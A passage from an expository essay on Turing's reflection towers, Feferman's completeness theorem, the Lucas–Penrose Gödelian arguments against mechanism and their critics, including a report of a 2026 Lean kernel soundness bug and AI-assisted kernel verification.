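Turing also expected the tower to reach a wider class of truths, the statements that a given machine is circle-free, meaning that it prints figures forever, but he couldn't prove it. He used axioms somewhat stronger than consistency statements, close to what logicians now call local reflection, which adds to a system F the axiom "if F proves S, then S" for each sentence S.

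Solomon Feferman showed that towers of local reflection cannot prove every true statement that a machine is circle-free, whatever notation is chosen. Each new axiom has the form "if F proves S, then S". If F proves S, the axiom adds nothing. If F doesn't prove S, a search of F for a proof of S never halts, and the axiom follows from that fact because its "if" part is false. So everything the tower proves already follows from F0 and the true statements of the form "this program never halts", but some true statements that a machine is circle-free do not follow from those.

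The remedy is a stronger axiom, uniform reflection, which applies to statements with a blank for a number. The axiom is "for every number x, if F proves S(x), then S(x)". A system may prove S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on separately without proving that S holds for every number. Uniform reflection allows that conclusion from the fact that F proves each case. Feferman proved in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962) that, with this axiom, the tower reaches every true sentence of arithmetic at some level below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

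Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, describe the original proof as little known, perhaps because it is so difficult, and give new ones. The simplest has three parts:

1. For any sentence S of arithmetic, one can write a program that puts certain numbers in a line that has no endless way back exactly when S is true. The line arranges finite attempts at a systematic refutation of S. If S is false, some attempt can be continued forever, and that gives an endless way back.
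2. Peano arithmetic proves S if one adds the principle of induction along this line, which says that a property holds of every item if it always passes to an item from all the earlier ones.
3. A tower of uniform reflection built along the line, with one item added at the end, proves that principle.

Together, these give a tower that proves S whenever S is true. The first part depends on the truth of S, because the line is a correct notation only if S is true.

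Pakhomov and colleagues also find how long the line has to be. The length depends on how often "for every number" and "there is a number" alternate at the front of a sentence. For true sentences that begin with "for every", a line of length ω+1 is enough for three alternations, ω²+1 for five, and ω³+1 for seven, and no shorter length works for every such sentence. These lengths apply when the line can be given by any program that Peano arithmetic can prove puts its items in order. With the stricter notations that Turing and Feferman used, somewhat longer lines are enough. Turing found that ω+1 works for statements that a program never halts, and ω²+1 works for three alternations. Since every sentence has finitely many alternations, lines shorter than ω^ω are enough for all of arithmetic, which is well under Feferman's bound.

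Pakhomov and colleagues read this low bound as a negative result, because it shows that the number of levels needed to prove a sentence doesn't indicate how hard the sentence is to prove. When logicians use natural notations, ones chosen without regard to any particular sentence, the number of levels does track the strength of the systems. Franzén (2004), in *Transfinite Progressions*, distinguishes this line of research from Turing's and Feferman's and credits it with precise results about the strength of iterated reflection. But a single natural notation yields a single formal system, and Gödel's theorems still apply to that system.

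Torkel Franzén, quoted by Pakhomov and colleagues, called Feferman's theorem "a dramatic illustration of the role of intensionality in logic". Intensionality here means that the description of a set of axioms can matter as well as which axioms are in it. Two programs may print the same axioms while the statements of their consistency have quite different consequences, as with the two listings of Peano arithmetic. On this reading, the theorem shows a good deal about descriptions but does not reveal a new source of mathematical knowledge. That seems right to the extent that the notation is chosen by working backwards from the truth it is meant to prove.

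### Why a fixed program climbs only part of the way

Someone who could tell whether any given notation is correct could still escape by climbing, but Turing proved that no algorithm can tell this for every notation. Suppose a program could list correct notations, including at least one for every ordinal that has any. Another program could then place all their lines end to end, in the order listed. A person moving backwards along the combined line would enter an earlier section only finitely many times and make finitely many jumps within each section, so they could not move backwards forever. The combined line therefore has a correct notation. But it is longer than any line on the list, so the list leaves out its ordinal, which contradicts the assumption.

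This diagonal argument proves slightly more than the argument with D does. A program can list all the programs that halt, but no program can list all the correct notations, or even one for each ordinal that has a notation.

Anyone who uses a fixed rule to list only correct notations, and collects what their towers prove, ends up with the theorems of one formal system, which has its own Gödel program. Feferman proved that one can choose a notation for each ordinal that has one, with each extending those before it, so that the single resulting tower proves every truth of arithmetic. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), no choice that achieves this has even a Σ¹₁ definition, a kind that goes far beyond anything an algorithm could follow. The paper adds that Feferman himself stressed the limited significance of such results for knowledge.

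The theorem leaves open whether people recognise correct notations better than any program does. Anybody who follows the argument about jumping back from 0 sees that 1, 2, 3, ..., 0 is a legitimate line, and mathematicians have proved the same of far longer ones. But those proofs are ordinary mathematics, and as far as anyone knows, a program that searches for proofs in ZFC, perhaps with a few further axioms, would find them too. Showing that people do better would require an unlimited run of such recognitions that no program could match.

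### Intuition and ingenuity

Turing explained his purpose using two faculties that mathematicians combine, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of making spontaneous judgments "which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning", and which are often but not always correct. Ingenuity aids intuition by arranging propositions, and perhaps drawings, so that each intuitive step is hard to doubt. He left out the ability to distinguish interesting topics from dull ones, which he considered even more important.

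A formal system replaces many intuitive judgments with a few initial ones about its axioms and rules. After that, finding a proof takes only ingenuity, and given unlimited time it doesn't take even that, because a program can search through all the proofs. Some mathematicians before Gödel had hoped that a finite set of rules would remove the need for intuition. Gödel's theorem ended that hope, so Turing tried to limit intuition to judging whether a given notation is correct and to leave everything else to a machine.

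Turing succeeded in the sense that the completeness theorems make this one kind of judgment sufficient for all the truths they cover, but the judgment becomes as hard as all the questions it replaces. The biographical article *Alan Turing* notes that in this period he accepted intuitive recognition of truth uncritically and did not suggest what the brain physically does in such a moment. The 1939 paper therefore identifies where a non-mechanical step would have to occur, but leaves open whether human intuition supplies it.

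### Good, Lucas and Hofstadter on stepping outside

Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine is equal to a human mind, because a person can always see the truth of a machine's Gödel sentence. Good replied in a 1967 paper, later reprinted as *Human and Machine Logic* (Good, 2003). He imagined a human operator playing one-upmanship against a computer. If the computer runs the system Fn, the operator can print the Gödel sentence that Fn will never print. Good called the victory hollow, because the rule for constructing a Gödel sentence is itself a program. A second computer with that program could replace the operator, and the first computer could use the same program to print the Gödel sentences for the whole sequence of systems.

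Adding levels past ω is equally mechanical once somebody supplies a notation for the ordinals. Good concluded that opponents of mechanism could no longer rely on Gödel's theorem alone and had to base their argument on counting through the ordinals. He believed that a well-written program could count as far as any person could. If an opponent described how to improve a given program, a programmer could automate the improvement, and if the opponent gave no description, there was no argument to answer.

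Lucas (2003), in *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder*, agreed that a contest in which each side can always trump the other's last move ends in a draw. But he had proposed a different game, in which the mechanist claims that a specified machine equals a particular person, and the person refutes the claim by producing as true a sentence that this machine cannot produce. It doesn't matter if another machine can produce the sentence, because the mechanist had not claimed that machine was the person's equal. If the mechanist switches to it, the person refutes that claim in the same way. Lucas concluded that minds are "not effortlessly superior, but incontrovertibly unequal" to any machine.

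Lucas is right that a second computer does not show that the first matched the person. The weak point in his reply is the assumption that the person can always see that the specified machine's Gödel sentence is true. This is easy for Fn if one accepts Peano arithmetic. But suppose the mechanist specifies a machine that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic and also asserts 0 = 1 if it ever finds an odd perfect number. Its Gödel sentence is true only if no odd perfect number exists, so nobody could see that it is true without settling whether one exists.

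The worry applies even to very familiar systems. Turing would not rely on a tower built over a version of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's formalisation of mathematics, calling this "most unsound" because nobody knew that all its theorems about numbers were true. A machine may contain a notation that is harder to judge than any of these systems.

Good's position also has a gap. If the mechanist may always switch to a better program, the claim that some single program matches a person is never tested. Good's belief that a program could count as far as people can is close to mechanism itself, so it cannot be a reason to accept mechanism.

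Douglas Hofstadter took Good's side of the argument further in the chapter "Jumping out of the System" of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He follows the tower upwards from his own version of arithmetic and asks why a program that adds Gödel sentences could not do everything that Lucas does. The program eventually lacks a name for the next ordinal, because no single system of names covers them all and someone has to keep inventing new kinds of name. Hofstadter argues that people have the same limitation, since the names grow more and more complicated until any given person fails to see how to continue.

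Hofstadter does not deny that people step back from what they are doing. Early in the book he treats this as a mark of intelligence, but he also describes a chess program that did something similar. It was the weakest in its tournament, but it resigned hopeless games. He thinks it is a mistake to believe that anyone steps completely outside their own thinking. A program that rewrites part of itself does so by following its instructions, and a person who reflects on their own thinking still uses the same brain to do it. Hofstadter offers this as a comparison and does not prove that the brain follows instructions in the relevant sense. Still, the everyday experience of stepping back does not establish that people can do so without limit, since the experience would be much the same if they could not.

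### Reflection compared with an oracle

The same 1939 paper also describes higher levels of a quite different kind. Turing imagined "a kind of oracle", a device that answers questions no algorithm can answer, and said nothing about its nature except that it could not be a machine. A computer with an oracle runs as usual, except that at certain steps it submits a question and receives the right answer. Turing's oracle determined whether a given machine is circle-free. A simpler oracle determines whether a given ordinary program halts on a given input.

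A halting oracle is much stronger than reflection. Each step up the reflection tower yields a new formal system whose theorems an ordinary program can list, and that system leaves its own Gödel program open. A halting oracle settles all the ordinary Gödel programs at once. It also settles Con(F) for every formal system F, because Con(F) is the statement that a certain search never stops. A player with this oracle could win every round of Lucas's matching game, including the one about odd perfect numbers.

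But machines with a halting oracle have a halting problem of their own. Suppose that one of them, H′, could decide whether any machine with this oracle halts. A machine D′, built from H′ as D was built from H, needs the oracle only to run H′, so it is a machine of the same kind, and H′ fails on it for the same reason that H fails on D. The oracle cannot help because it decides halting only for ordinary programs, and D′ is not one. A stronger oracle could decide whether machines like D′ halt, but the same argument would apply to the machines that used it.

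Even a mind with access to an oracle, perhaps through a physical process of the kind Roger Penrose has proposed, could do things no machine can but still couldn't solve every halting problem. A halting oracle also wouldn't be enough to recognise all the correct notations. Pakhomov and colleagues show in the first part of their proof that every sentence of arithmetic has a corresponding line that is a correct notation exactly when the sentence is true. The claim that a given machine with a halting oracle eventually stops can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, and a halting oracle can't settle all such sentences. A person who recognised every correct notation could therefore do far more than solve the ordinary halting problem.

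## Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem and the replies to it

Turing answered a version of Lucas's argument fourteen years before Lucas published it. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, he considered the objection that computers cannot be intelligent because every machine must fail to answer some questions in certain classes of mathematical problems, whereas a mathematician who gets stuck can look for new methods and ought to succeed eventually. Turing thought this comparison was unfair to the machine. A designer could let a machine give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer, and mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods. People overlook the mathematician's mistakes but would not forgive the machine's. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's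 *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, returned to the question under the name "the mathematical objection". The paper describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. An interrogator who knows some logic could describe a machine closely related to the one in the game and ask whether the described machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. For a suitable description, the machine in the game will answer wrongly or not at all. Turing accepted this, but replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that people give too many wrong answers themselves to have much reason to feel superior. He added that someone who catches out one machine has beaten only that one, and that there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines".

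In *Gödel's Proof* (1958), a short book for general readers, Ernest Nagel and James R. Newman suggested that a machine with a fixed set of instructions could not match the human mind in mathematics, because Gödel had shown that no fixed set of axioms and rules captures all of arithmetic. They allowed that the brain might have limits of its own. *Godel on the mathematician's mind and Turing Machine* (Hipólito, 2014) places their book before Lucas in the history of arguments from Gödel against mechanism.

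Hilary Putnam replied to this kind of argument in 1960. Suppose that a Turing machine T proves exactly the mathematical statements that Putnam can prove. To show that he can in fact do more than T, he would have to prove a statement that T cannot. Gödel's method gives him a candidate, U. But he can prove only that if T is consistent, then U is true, and T can prove that as well. To prove U itself, he would need a proof that T is consistent, which he thought he was unlikely to find if T was very complicated.

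### The argument of 1961

Lucas read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published it two years later. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, uses a Gödel sentence, a formula that in effect says of itself that a given formal system cannot prove it. The statement that a system's Gödel program never halts is a sentence of this kind. The argument goes as follows:

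1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions. If it makes random choices, it chooses only among steps that the rules allow.
2. The arithmetical statements that it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system F.
3. A machine that models a mind must be able to do simple arithmetic and must be consistent.
4. By Gödel's first theorem, F then has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
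5. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
6. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of that person's mind.
7. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone specifies, so mechanism is false.

The last step is the same game as in Lucas's exchange with Good, in which the mechanist must first specify one definite machine. Lucas grants that a machine might simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour but denies that one machine could simulate all of it, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others.

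Lucas thought this answered Turing's remark that a person cannot triumph over all machines at once. The question a machine fails on may be trivial, and machines may be far better than people at most arithmetic, but Lucas held that a single failure shows that the machine is not the same as a mind.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect he read at a Turing conference in Brighton in 1990, Lucas (2003) explains why he did not use the halting problem. Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies to machines directly, but it shows only that a machine can't do something, and it isn't obvious that a mind could do it either. Lucas thought Gödel's theorem was better for his argument because it also shows that the Gödel sentence, which the machine can't prove, is true. The two theorems differ less than he suggested, because a person can also learn a truth that the detector W misses from E,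 the program that defeats it, provided that W is never wrong.

### Whether a machine's statements are the theorems of a formal system

Most critics accept that a Turing machine that prints statements corresponds to a formal system, but some doubt that a machine good enough to model a person would only print theorems. Carl Hempel and Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that also guesses. It could adopt an unproved statement such as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drop it if it found a contradiction. Such a machine might come to accept its own Gödel sentence.

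Lucas objected that a machine that guesses might accept the negation of the Gödel sentence and never detect the mistake, since the resulting system would be consistent though unsound. The machine would therefore need good rules for guessing, and he argued that Gödel's method could then be applied to the machine and its rules together. If it guessed at random, nobody would call it intelligent. His answer is right about a machine that only adds axioms, but it is much less convincing for one that also removes them.

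Daniel Dennett objected that people do not sit around uttering theorems. They joke, make slips, nod and talk nonsense. Lucas replied that if a machine could represent a whole person, it could also represent the part of the person that does arithmetic. David Boyer pointed out that a machine could reproduce any finished life. Lucas agreed that it would be easy to outwit him once he was dead, but said the dispute is about a living person who might still do many different things. His argument therefore concerns an idealised reasoner, whom nobody has observed.

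Judson Webb challenged Lucas's step from beating one machine to beating them all, using much the same dilemma as Good: either a machine can use Lucas's method too, or Lucas is not entitled to be sure that it will always work. Lucas conceded that he could not prove the general claim in a form that a machine could check. He described his case as a hard negative argument against each particular machine, together with a "hand-waving" positive argument that something similar will always work against the next one.

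Lucas defended the hand-waving by comparing himself with someone who argues against a finitist, a philosopher who rejects proofs by mathematical induction. Suppose the finitist admits that 0 has some property and that whenever a number has it, the next number does too. Lucas can refute the finitist about any particular number, and he can reasonably conclude that all numbers have the property, although the finitist won't accept this as proved. The comparison shows that a person can have good reasons to go beyond a particular set of rules, but Webb had no need to deny that. Computers also use induction as a rule, so the comparison gives no example of going beyond all programs.

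### Knowing that the system is consistent

Most of the dispute is about whether a person can see that F's Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning gives the person only Putnam's conditional, that the sentence is true if F is consistent. The person would also need to know that F, the system modelling their own reasoning, is consistent, and it is unclear how they could know this. Lucas saw the difficulty himself: "At best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are."

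There are good reasons to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, including Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof, which uses induction along a well-ordering much longer than that of the natural numbers. But a machine that produced everything a person could ever come to accept about numbers might be specified by something like a wiring diagram of a brain, and a reader might not be able to tell from the diagram that the machine will never contradict itself.

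A person might try to avoid reading the diagram by arguing, "I am consistent. The mechanist says that I am machine M. So M is consistent, and its Gödel sentence is true." But the person doesn't believe the mechanist, so they can conclude only that "if I am M, then M's Gödel sentence is true", and M could assert this about itself without contradiction. To assert the Gödel sentence outright, the person would have to know that they are M. So a person who knows that they are consistent might still be M, if they could never establish which machine they are. Paul Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion in 1967, and logicians have since studied it with formal models of knowledge.

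Lucas also replied to Putnam that the mechanist, who proposes the machine, should guarantee its consistency, since nobody would take an inconsistent machine seriously as a model of a mind. The person can then rely on that guarantee for the missing premise. The logician Hao Wang objected that no procedure can determine, for every system, whether it is consistent. Lucas answered that we can often tell, and that the mechanist should rule out inconsistent candidates before proposing a machine.

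Lucas also proposed asking the mechanist a single question, whether the machine will ever affirm its own Gödel sentence. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent. If the answer is no, the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent system would prove every statement, and a person can conclude that the Gödel sentence is true.

Asking whether the machine will ever affirm its Gödel sentence is the same as asking whether its Gödel program halts. A mechanist who answers "it never will" has told the person the truth that the person was supposed to see without help. Lucas thought that a mechanist who didn't know the answer should find out. That may be a fair rule for a debate, but it doesn't settle whether mechanism is true. Some machine could agree with a person on every question of arithmetic even if nobody could ever vouch for its consistency. The mechanist would then be right but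 unable to start the debate on terms Lucas would accept.

### Trusted systems that turned out to be inconsistent

Gottlob Frege, who invented much of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he took to be laws of logic. One of them implied that for any condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. In June 1902, while the second volume of Frege's work was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. That collection would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. This is a diagonal argument, like the one in which D does the opposite of what H predicts.

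Frege admitted he had always found this axiom less obvious than the others. He added an appendix with a weaker version, but logicians later derived a contradiction from that too, assuming only that there are at least two things. So one of the best logicians in history misjudged the consistency of both a short list of axioms he had chosen himself and his repaired version of it.

Lucas thought it just conceivable that ordinary arithmetic would turn out to be inconsistent, as this early set theory had. Mathematicians would then, he argued, throw out the faulty axioms and formalise their idea of number again, and they would once more have a system that they believe to be consistent but cannot prove to be so. If no consistent system of arithmetic were possible at all, he thought, people would have to give up "the whole of thought".

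A failure in 2026 involved the kernel of Lean, a language in which people and AI systems write proofs for a computer to check. The kernel is a small core program that must accept each proof. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. A disproof would mean that, for some starting number, a program that repeats these steps until it reaches 1 never halts.

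The disproof was invalid because it relied on an error in Lean's kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the error to how the kernel handled definitions in which one data type appears inside another. The kernel built a simplified helper type for these definitions, and some parts of the original were dropped before the kernel had checked them. It could therefore miss an expression that broke Lean's rules, and that expression could lead to a proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. According to the release note from Lean (2026), a malicious program could have made the kernel accept any theorem.

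An independent checker called nanoda, written in another programming language, had also accepted the disproof. It checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both flaws. De Moura stresses that the fault lay in the program, not in the theory behind Lean. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, cautions against a more dramatic reading of such cases, and writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

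Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, mentions bugs like Lean's in Isabelle, the proof assistant he created, and in many others, and says that for all he knows somebody will find a monstrous new one tomorrow. He doubted the value of a second checker because he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that a second checker, nanoda, caught all of them.

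In October Lean began to ship with a kernel called con-leche, which Anthropic's AI system Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second theorem Lean, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency outright. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, the kind that let the Collatz disproof through. Anyone who wants to know whether Lean is consistent must still rely on set theory and on the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program.

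These cases make it hard to believe that a person can see the consistency of every system, including one presented as a description of their own mind, though people may still know that some systems are consistent.

### Inconsistent reasoners

Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that humans might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem would then put no limit on them, because an inconsistent system proves every statement. If a system proves both p and not-p, it can prove any statement q, such as "0 = 1", because p implies "p or q", and "p or q" together with not-p implies q.

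Lucas replied that people are nothing like this. They sometimes contradict themselves, but they will not say just anything, and when they notice a contradiction they withdraw one side of it. He compared their inconsistencies to a machine's occasional malfunctions rather than its normal operation. He added that we must assume we are consistent if we are to think at all, and that we can resolve to root out any inconsistency we find.

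But a system can be inconsistent for a long time without anyone noticing. Frege derived a great deal of arithmetic from his axioms and never came across a proof that 0 = 1. Lean's kernel would have accepted a proof of any statement, but only if somebody sent it a peculiar definition directly, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches such definitions. The kernel followed its code exactly, but the code was wrong. A person's refusal to assert some statements is therefore weak evidence that the principles they reason by are consistent.

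In 1990 Lucas considered the possibility that human reasoning contains an inconsistency so deep that it would take longer than a lifetime to come to light. He conceded that against this "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing", but replied that mechanists rely on scientific reasoning and have no right to do so if all reasoning is ultimately inconsistent. That inference is too quick, because a flaw in one part of someone's reasoning doesn't make all their arguments worthless. Frege's system was inconsistent, yet most of his derivation of arithmetic was sound, and later logicians rebuilt it on a principle that they have good reason to think consistent.

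### Reasoners who correct themselves

The stronger part of Lucas's reply is that people correct their mistakes. He considered a machine that tries to do the same with a stop-rule. Whenever it proves both p and not-p, it rejects the longer proof. Lucas called this arbitrary, because the machine would use a rule of inference in some arguments and refuse it in others, just to avoid contradictions. People who find that an axiom leads to a contradiction give it up altogether. Mathematicians did broadly that after Russell's letter, replacing the failed principle with more restricted ones.

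A machine can also give up an axiom altogether, however. Lucas allowed for this and said that a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results. Here is a very simple program that corrects itself:

```
C(P):
    answer "never halts"
    run P
    if P stops: change the answer to "halts"
```

C changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is right for every program P. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because while P is still running nobody can tell whether C's answer is final. The programs for which C's final answer is "never halts" are exactly the programs that run forever, and no computer can list those. So no formal system has C's final answers as its theorems, although C is an ordinary three-line program.

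Gödel's theorem applies to lists that a program can produce, as Lucas acknowledges in a footnote to his paper. A program can list everything that C says, but that list contains contradictions because it includes answers that C later withdrew. C's final answers are consistent, but no program can list them. If people resemble a self-correcting machine, what they assert along the way may be inconsistent, and their final conclusions need not be the theorems of any formal system. Lucas's argument needs a single set of statements that is consistent and that a program can list, and a reasoner who makes mistakes and corrects them may not provide one. Turing made a similar point in 1947 about machines that make no pretence of being infallible.

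C is accurate in the end, but it has no way to detect when it has finished. The same is probably true of people in part of their mathematics. For example, until Russell wrote to him in June 1902 about a contradiction in his system, Frege had no way to tell that he would have to give up his axioms.

### David Lewis on what Lucas would have to do

In *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked which ability would put Lucas beyond every machine. Lewis started with Peano arithmetic and added a rule that lets one infer, from any set of sentences already accepted, however large, that the set is consistent. He called the result Lucas arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is sound, every theorem of Lucas arithmetic is true. No machine can list all of these theorems and nothing else, because the rule would then yield a statement of consistency that the machine could not prove.

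So if Lucas could recognise every theorem of Lucas arithmetic, he would not be a machine. Lewis saw no reason to think that he could. To use the new rule on an infinite set, a person has to know that everything a program will ever print belongs to Lucas arithmetic. Lucas can establish this for some programs, such as one that prints the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so he can prove more than Peano arithmetic can, but so can a suitable machine. Recognising such programs in general is much like recognising the correct notations for ordinals, which no algorithm can do and nobody has shown that people can do.

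Lucas protested that he had never claimed such a general ability, only that he could refute each mechanist who named a machine. Lewis replied in a second paper, *Lucas against Mechanism II* (1979). If the argument depends on the mechanist speaking first, then the mechanist's statement is an input, and a machine's output can depend on its input. Suppose the mechanist tells Lucas "you are M", and Lucas responds with a Gödel sentence for M. M's output may differ depending on whether it has been given the input "you are M". If Lucas's sentence is the Gödel sentence for the statements M produces without that input, then M might also produce this sentence when given the input, so Lucas has not shown that he differs from M.

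If the sentence is the Gödel sentence for what M produces after the accusation, M cannot produce it in that situation without being inconsistent. But then Lucas needs a reason to believe that M's statements after the accusation are consistent, and that reason can't depend on his being M. Putnam had already asked how one could know this.

### Where the argument stands

If Lucas's argument worked, it would refute the theory that the human mind is a computer, and also the idea that a machine could in principle have all human cognitive abilities, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains. According to the 2025 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Gödel's theorems, there is "wide consensus" that arguments of this kind fail. *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, in the journal *Studia Semiotyczne*, calls the argument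 "a thoroughly dead horse".

Not all of Lucas's early critics were mechanists. C. H. Whiteley's reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), disputes his conclusion without defending mechanism, arguing that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could not settle the matter. Whiteley also devised the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which is meant to show that Lucas has the same kind of limitation he attributed to machines.

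Lucas's critics each thought that the argument failed at a different point and accepted the points that the others attacked, which made him "increasingly persuaded" that he was not entirely wrong. Much of their disagreement arises because Lucas doesn't specify what "the machine" and "the mind" stand for. Putnam, Lewis and Webb could all agree that a machine limited to Peano arithmetic isn't a person's equal, because the argument runs into trouble only when the machine is a complete description of the person's own reasoning. Roger Penrose later tried to repair the argument for this case by starting from mathematicians' belief that their own methods are sound.

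## Penrose's arguments and the physics they require

Roger Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem in 1952 or 1953, when he sat in on a logic course as a graduate student at Cambridge. Until then his view of the mind had been close to what people now call strong AI, the idea that thinking is computation. It had also disturbed him that some mathematical truths might lie beyond human reason. In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, a reply to nine commentators, Penrose (1996) recalls that the lectures changed his mind. Gödel had shown how to go beyond any set of rules that one can trust, and Penrose concluded that human thought must be more than computation.

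Penrose argued for this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He also drew a conclusion about matter that Lucas had not. People are physical objects, so if their thinking goes beyond computation, some physical process must too. Penrose believes physicists have yet to discover the laws that govern it.

### An algorithm that certifies endless computations

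*Shadows of the Mind* states Gödel's theorem in terms of halting. Number all the computations that take one whole number as input, and write C_q(n) for the qth computation run on the input n. Let A be an algorithm that mathematicians might use to establish that computations never stop. A takes the pair (q, n), and it certifies that C_q(n) never stops by stopping itself. If it cannot establish this, it may go on working forever. Suppose that A is sound, so that C_q(n) really does run forever whenever A stops on (q, n). The argument then applies A to itself:

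1. Run A only on pairs of equal numbers, (n, n). This procedure depends on a single number, so it is one of the numbered computations, say the kth. For every n, running A on (n, n) is the computation C_k(n).
2. Let n be k. Running A on (k, k) is then the computation C_k(k).
3. If A stopped on (k, k), it would certify that C_k(k) never stops. But C_k(k) would have just stopped, so A would be unsound.
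4. So A does not stop on (k, k). C_k(k) therefore runs forever, and A never certifies that it does.

In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, a review of the book, Feferman (1995) describes the proof as a variant of Turing's diagonal argument and does not dispute it. The computation C_k(k) has the same role as the program E, on which the detector W failed.

Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow the four steps and learn that C_k(k) never stops, which A cannot certify. So A does not include everything this person can establish. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using a "knowably sound algorithm", one they could know to be sound.

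This conclusion does not refute mechanism. Mathematicians might be using an algorithm that is unsound, one that is too complicated for anyone to know, or one that they could write down but never recognize as sound. Penrose accepts these as logical possibilities but finds them implausible, and he points out that none of the nine commentators disputed the conclusion. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts the conclusion and says we should expect it if a sound formal system captures human reasoning, because such a system could not prove its own consistency.

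### Rules that nobody could check

Penrose tries to rule out an algorithm whose soundness people cannot recognise. If it consists of axioms and rules of inference, he argues, mathematicians could see that each axiom is true, and he thinks it very unlikely that they would rely on a rule they found dubious. They would therefore know that the whole system is sound, which the halting argument has shown to be impossible.

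Chalmers objects that an algorithm for human reasoning may not divide into parts of this kind. It could be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but one of the resulting rules might be almost as complicated as the simulation, and nobody could see that it is valid by looking at it.

A person might still learn from brain research which system describes their reasoning. Chalmers replies that this information would come from outside the system. A person could use it to prove something that the system could not prove without it, and this would not be a contradiction.

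Hilary Putnam, who had raised a similar objection to Lucas's kind of argument in 1960, described the gap more concretely. In his review of the book, also titled *Shadows of the mind*, Putnam (1995) imagines a program for an idealised mathematician that fills a volume the size of the New York telephone book. People could write the program down and still not understand it well enough to say whether it outputs only correct proofs. Yet a mathematician could know that each rule he or she consciously relies on is sound. According to Putnam, Penrose discusses programs simple enough to understand fully and programs too long for anyone to write down, but overlooks the ones in between.

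Penrose has another reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists. It would have to correctly answer questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, such as whether those axioms are consistent, and skill with such questions did not help our remote ancestors survive. He thinks natural selection more likely favoured a general ability to understand, which he takes to be non-computational.

But a general ability to learn and reason would have been just as useful to our ancestors if it were computational. The step Penrose mentions is also easy for a program, as Good pointed out in reply to Lucas. The hard part is knowing when the step is safe, and Frege's case shows that people can get this wrong.

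Penrose also considers how engineers might create such an algorithm. They could build robots that learn mathematics through training, simulated evolution and other computational procedures, which he collectively calls M. Nobody may understand the finished robots, but their makers know M. A program could therefore simulate M and list every statement about endless computations that the robots would ever firmly assert. If the robots knew M and trusted their own firm assertions, they could construct a Gödel sentence for the list and firmly assert it too, which is a contradiction because the sentence cannot be on the list. Penrose concludes that no such M could produce robots that understand mathematics. He also argues that if the robots make mistakes, no computable safeguard could remove their errors without bringing the contradiction back.

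The robots can generate the list because they know M, but to conclude that the statements on it are true, they must assume that they themselves are reliable. The argument therefore depends on whether a reasoner can be certain of its own soundness.

*Shadows of the Mind* presents part of this argument as a dialogue in which a robot mathematician follows the reasoning to its end and goes mad. Penrose added in 1996 that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could talk so easily and intelligently. Language models now talk this way, and Claude's consistency proof for a Lean kernel is substantial mathematics about a formal system. Penrose's prediction about computers was wrong, but the logical argument doesn't depend on it.

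### The second argument

Chapter 3 of *Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which Chalmers considered more interesting than the first and which, he noted, most commentators had missed. It does not require a person to examine a formal system and see that it is sound. The version in Penrose's 1996 reply goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof that is in principle available to people. Penrose shortens this supposition to "I am F".
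2. Human methods of proof are sound. So if I am F, then F is sound.
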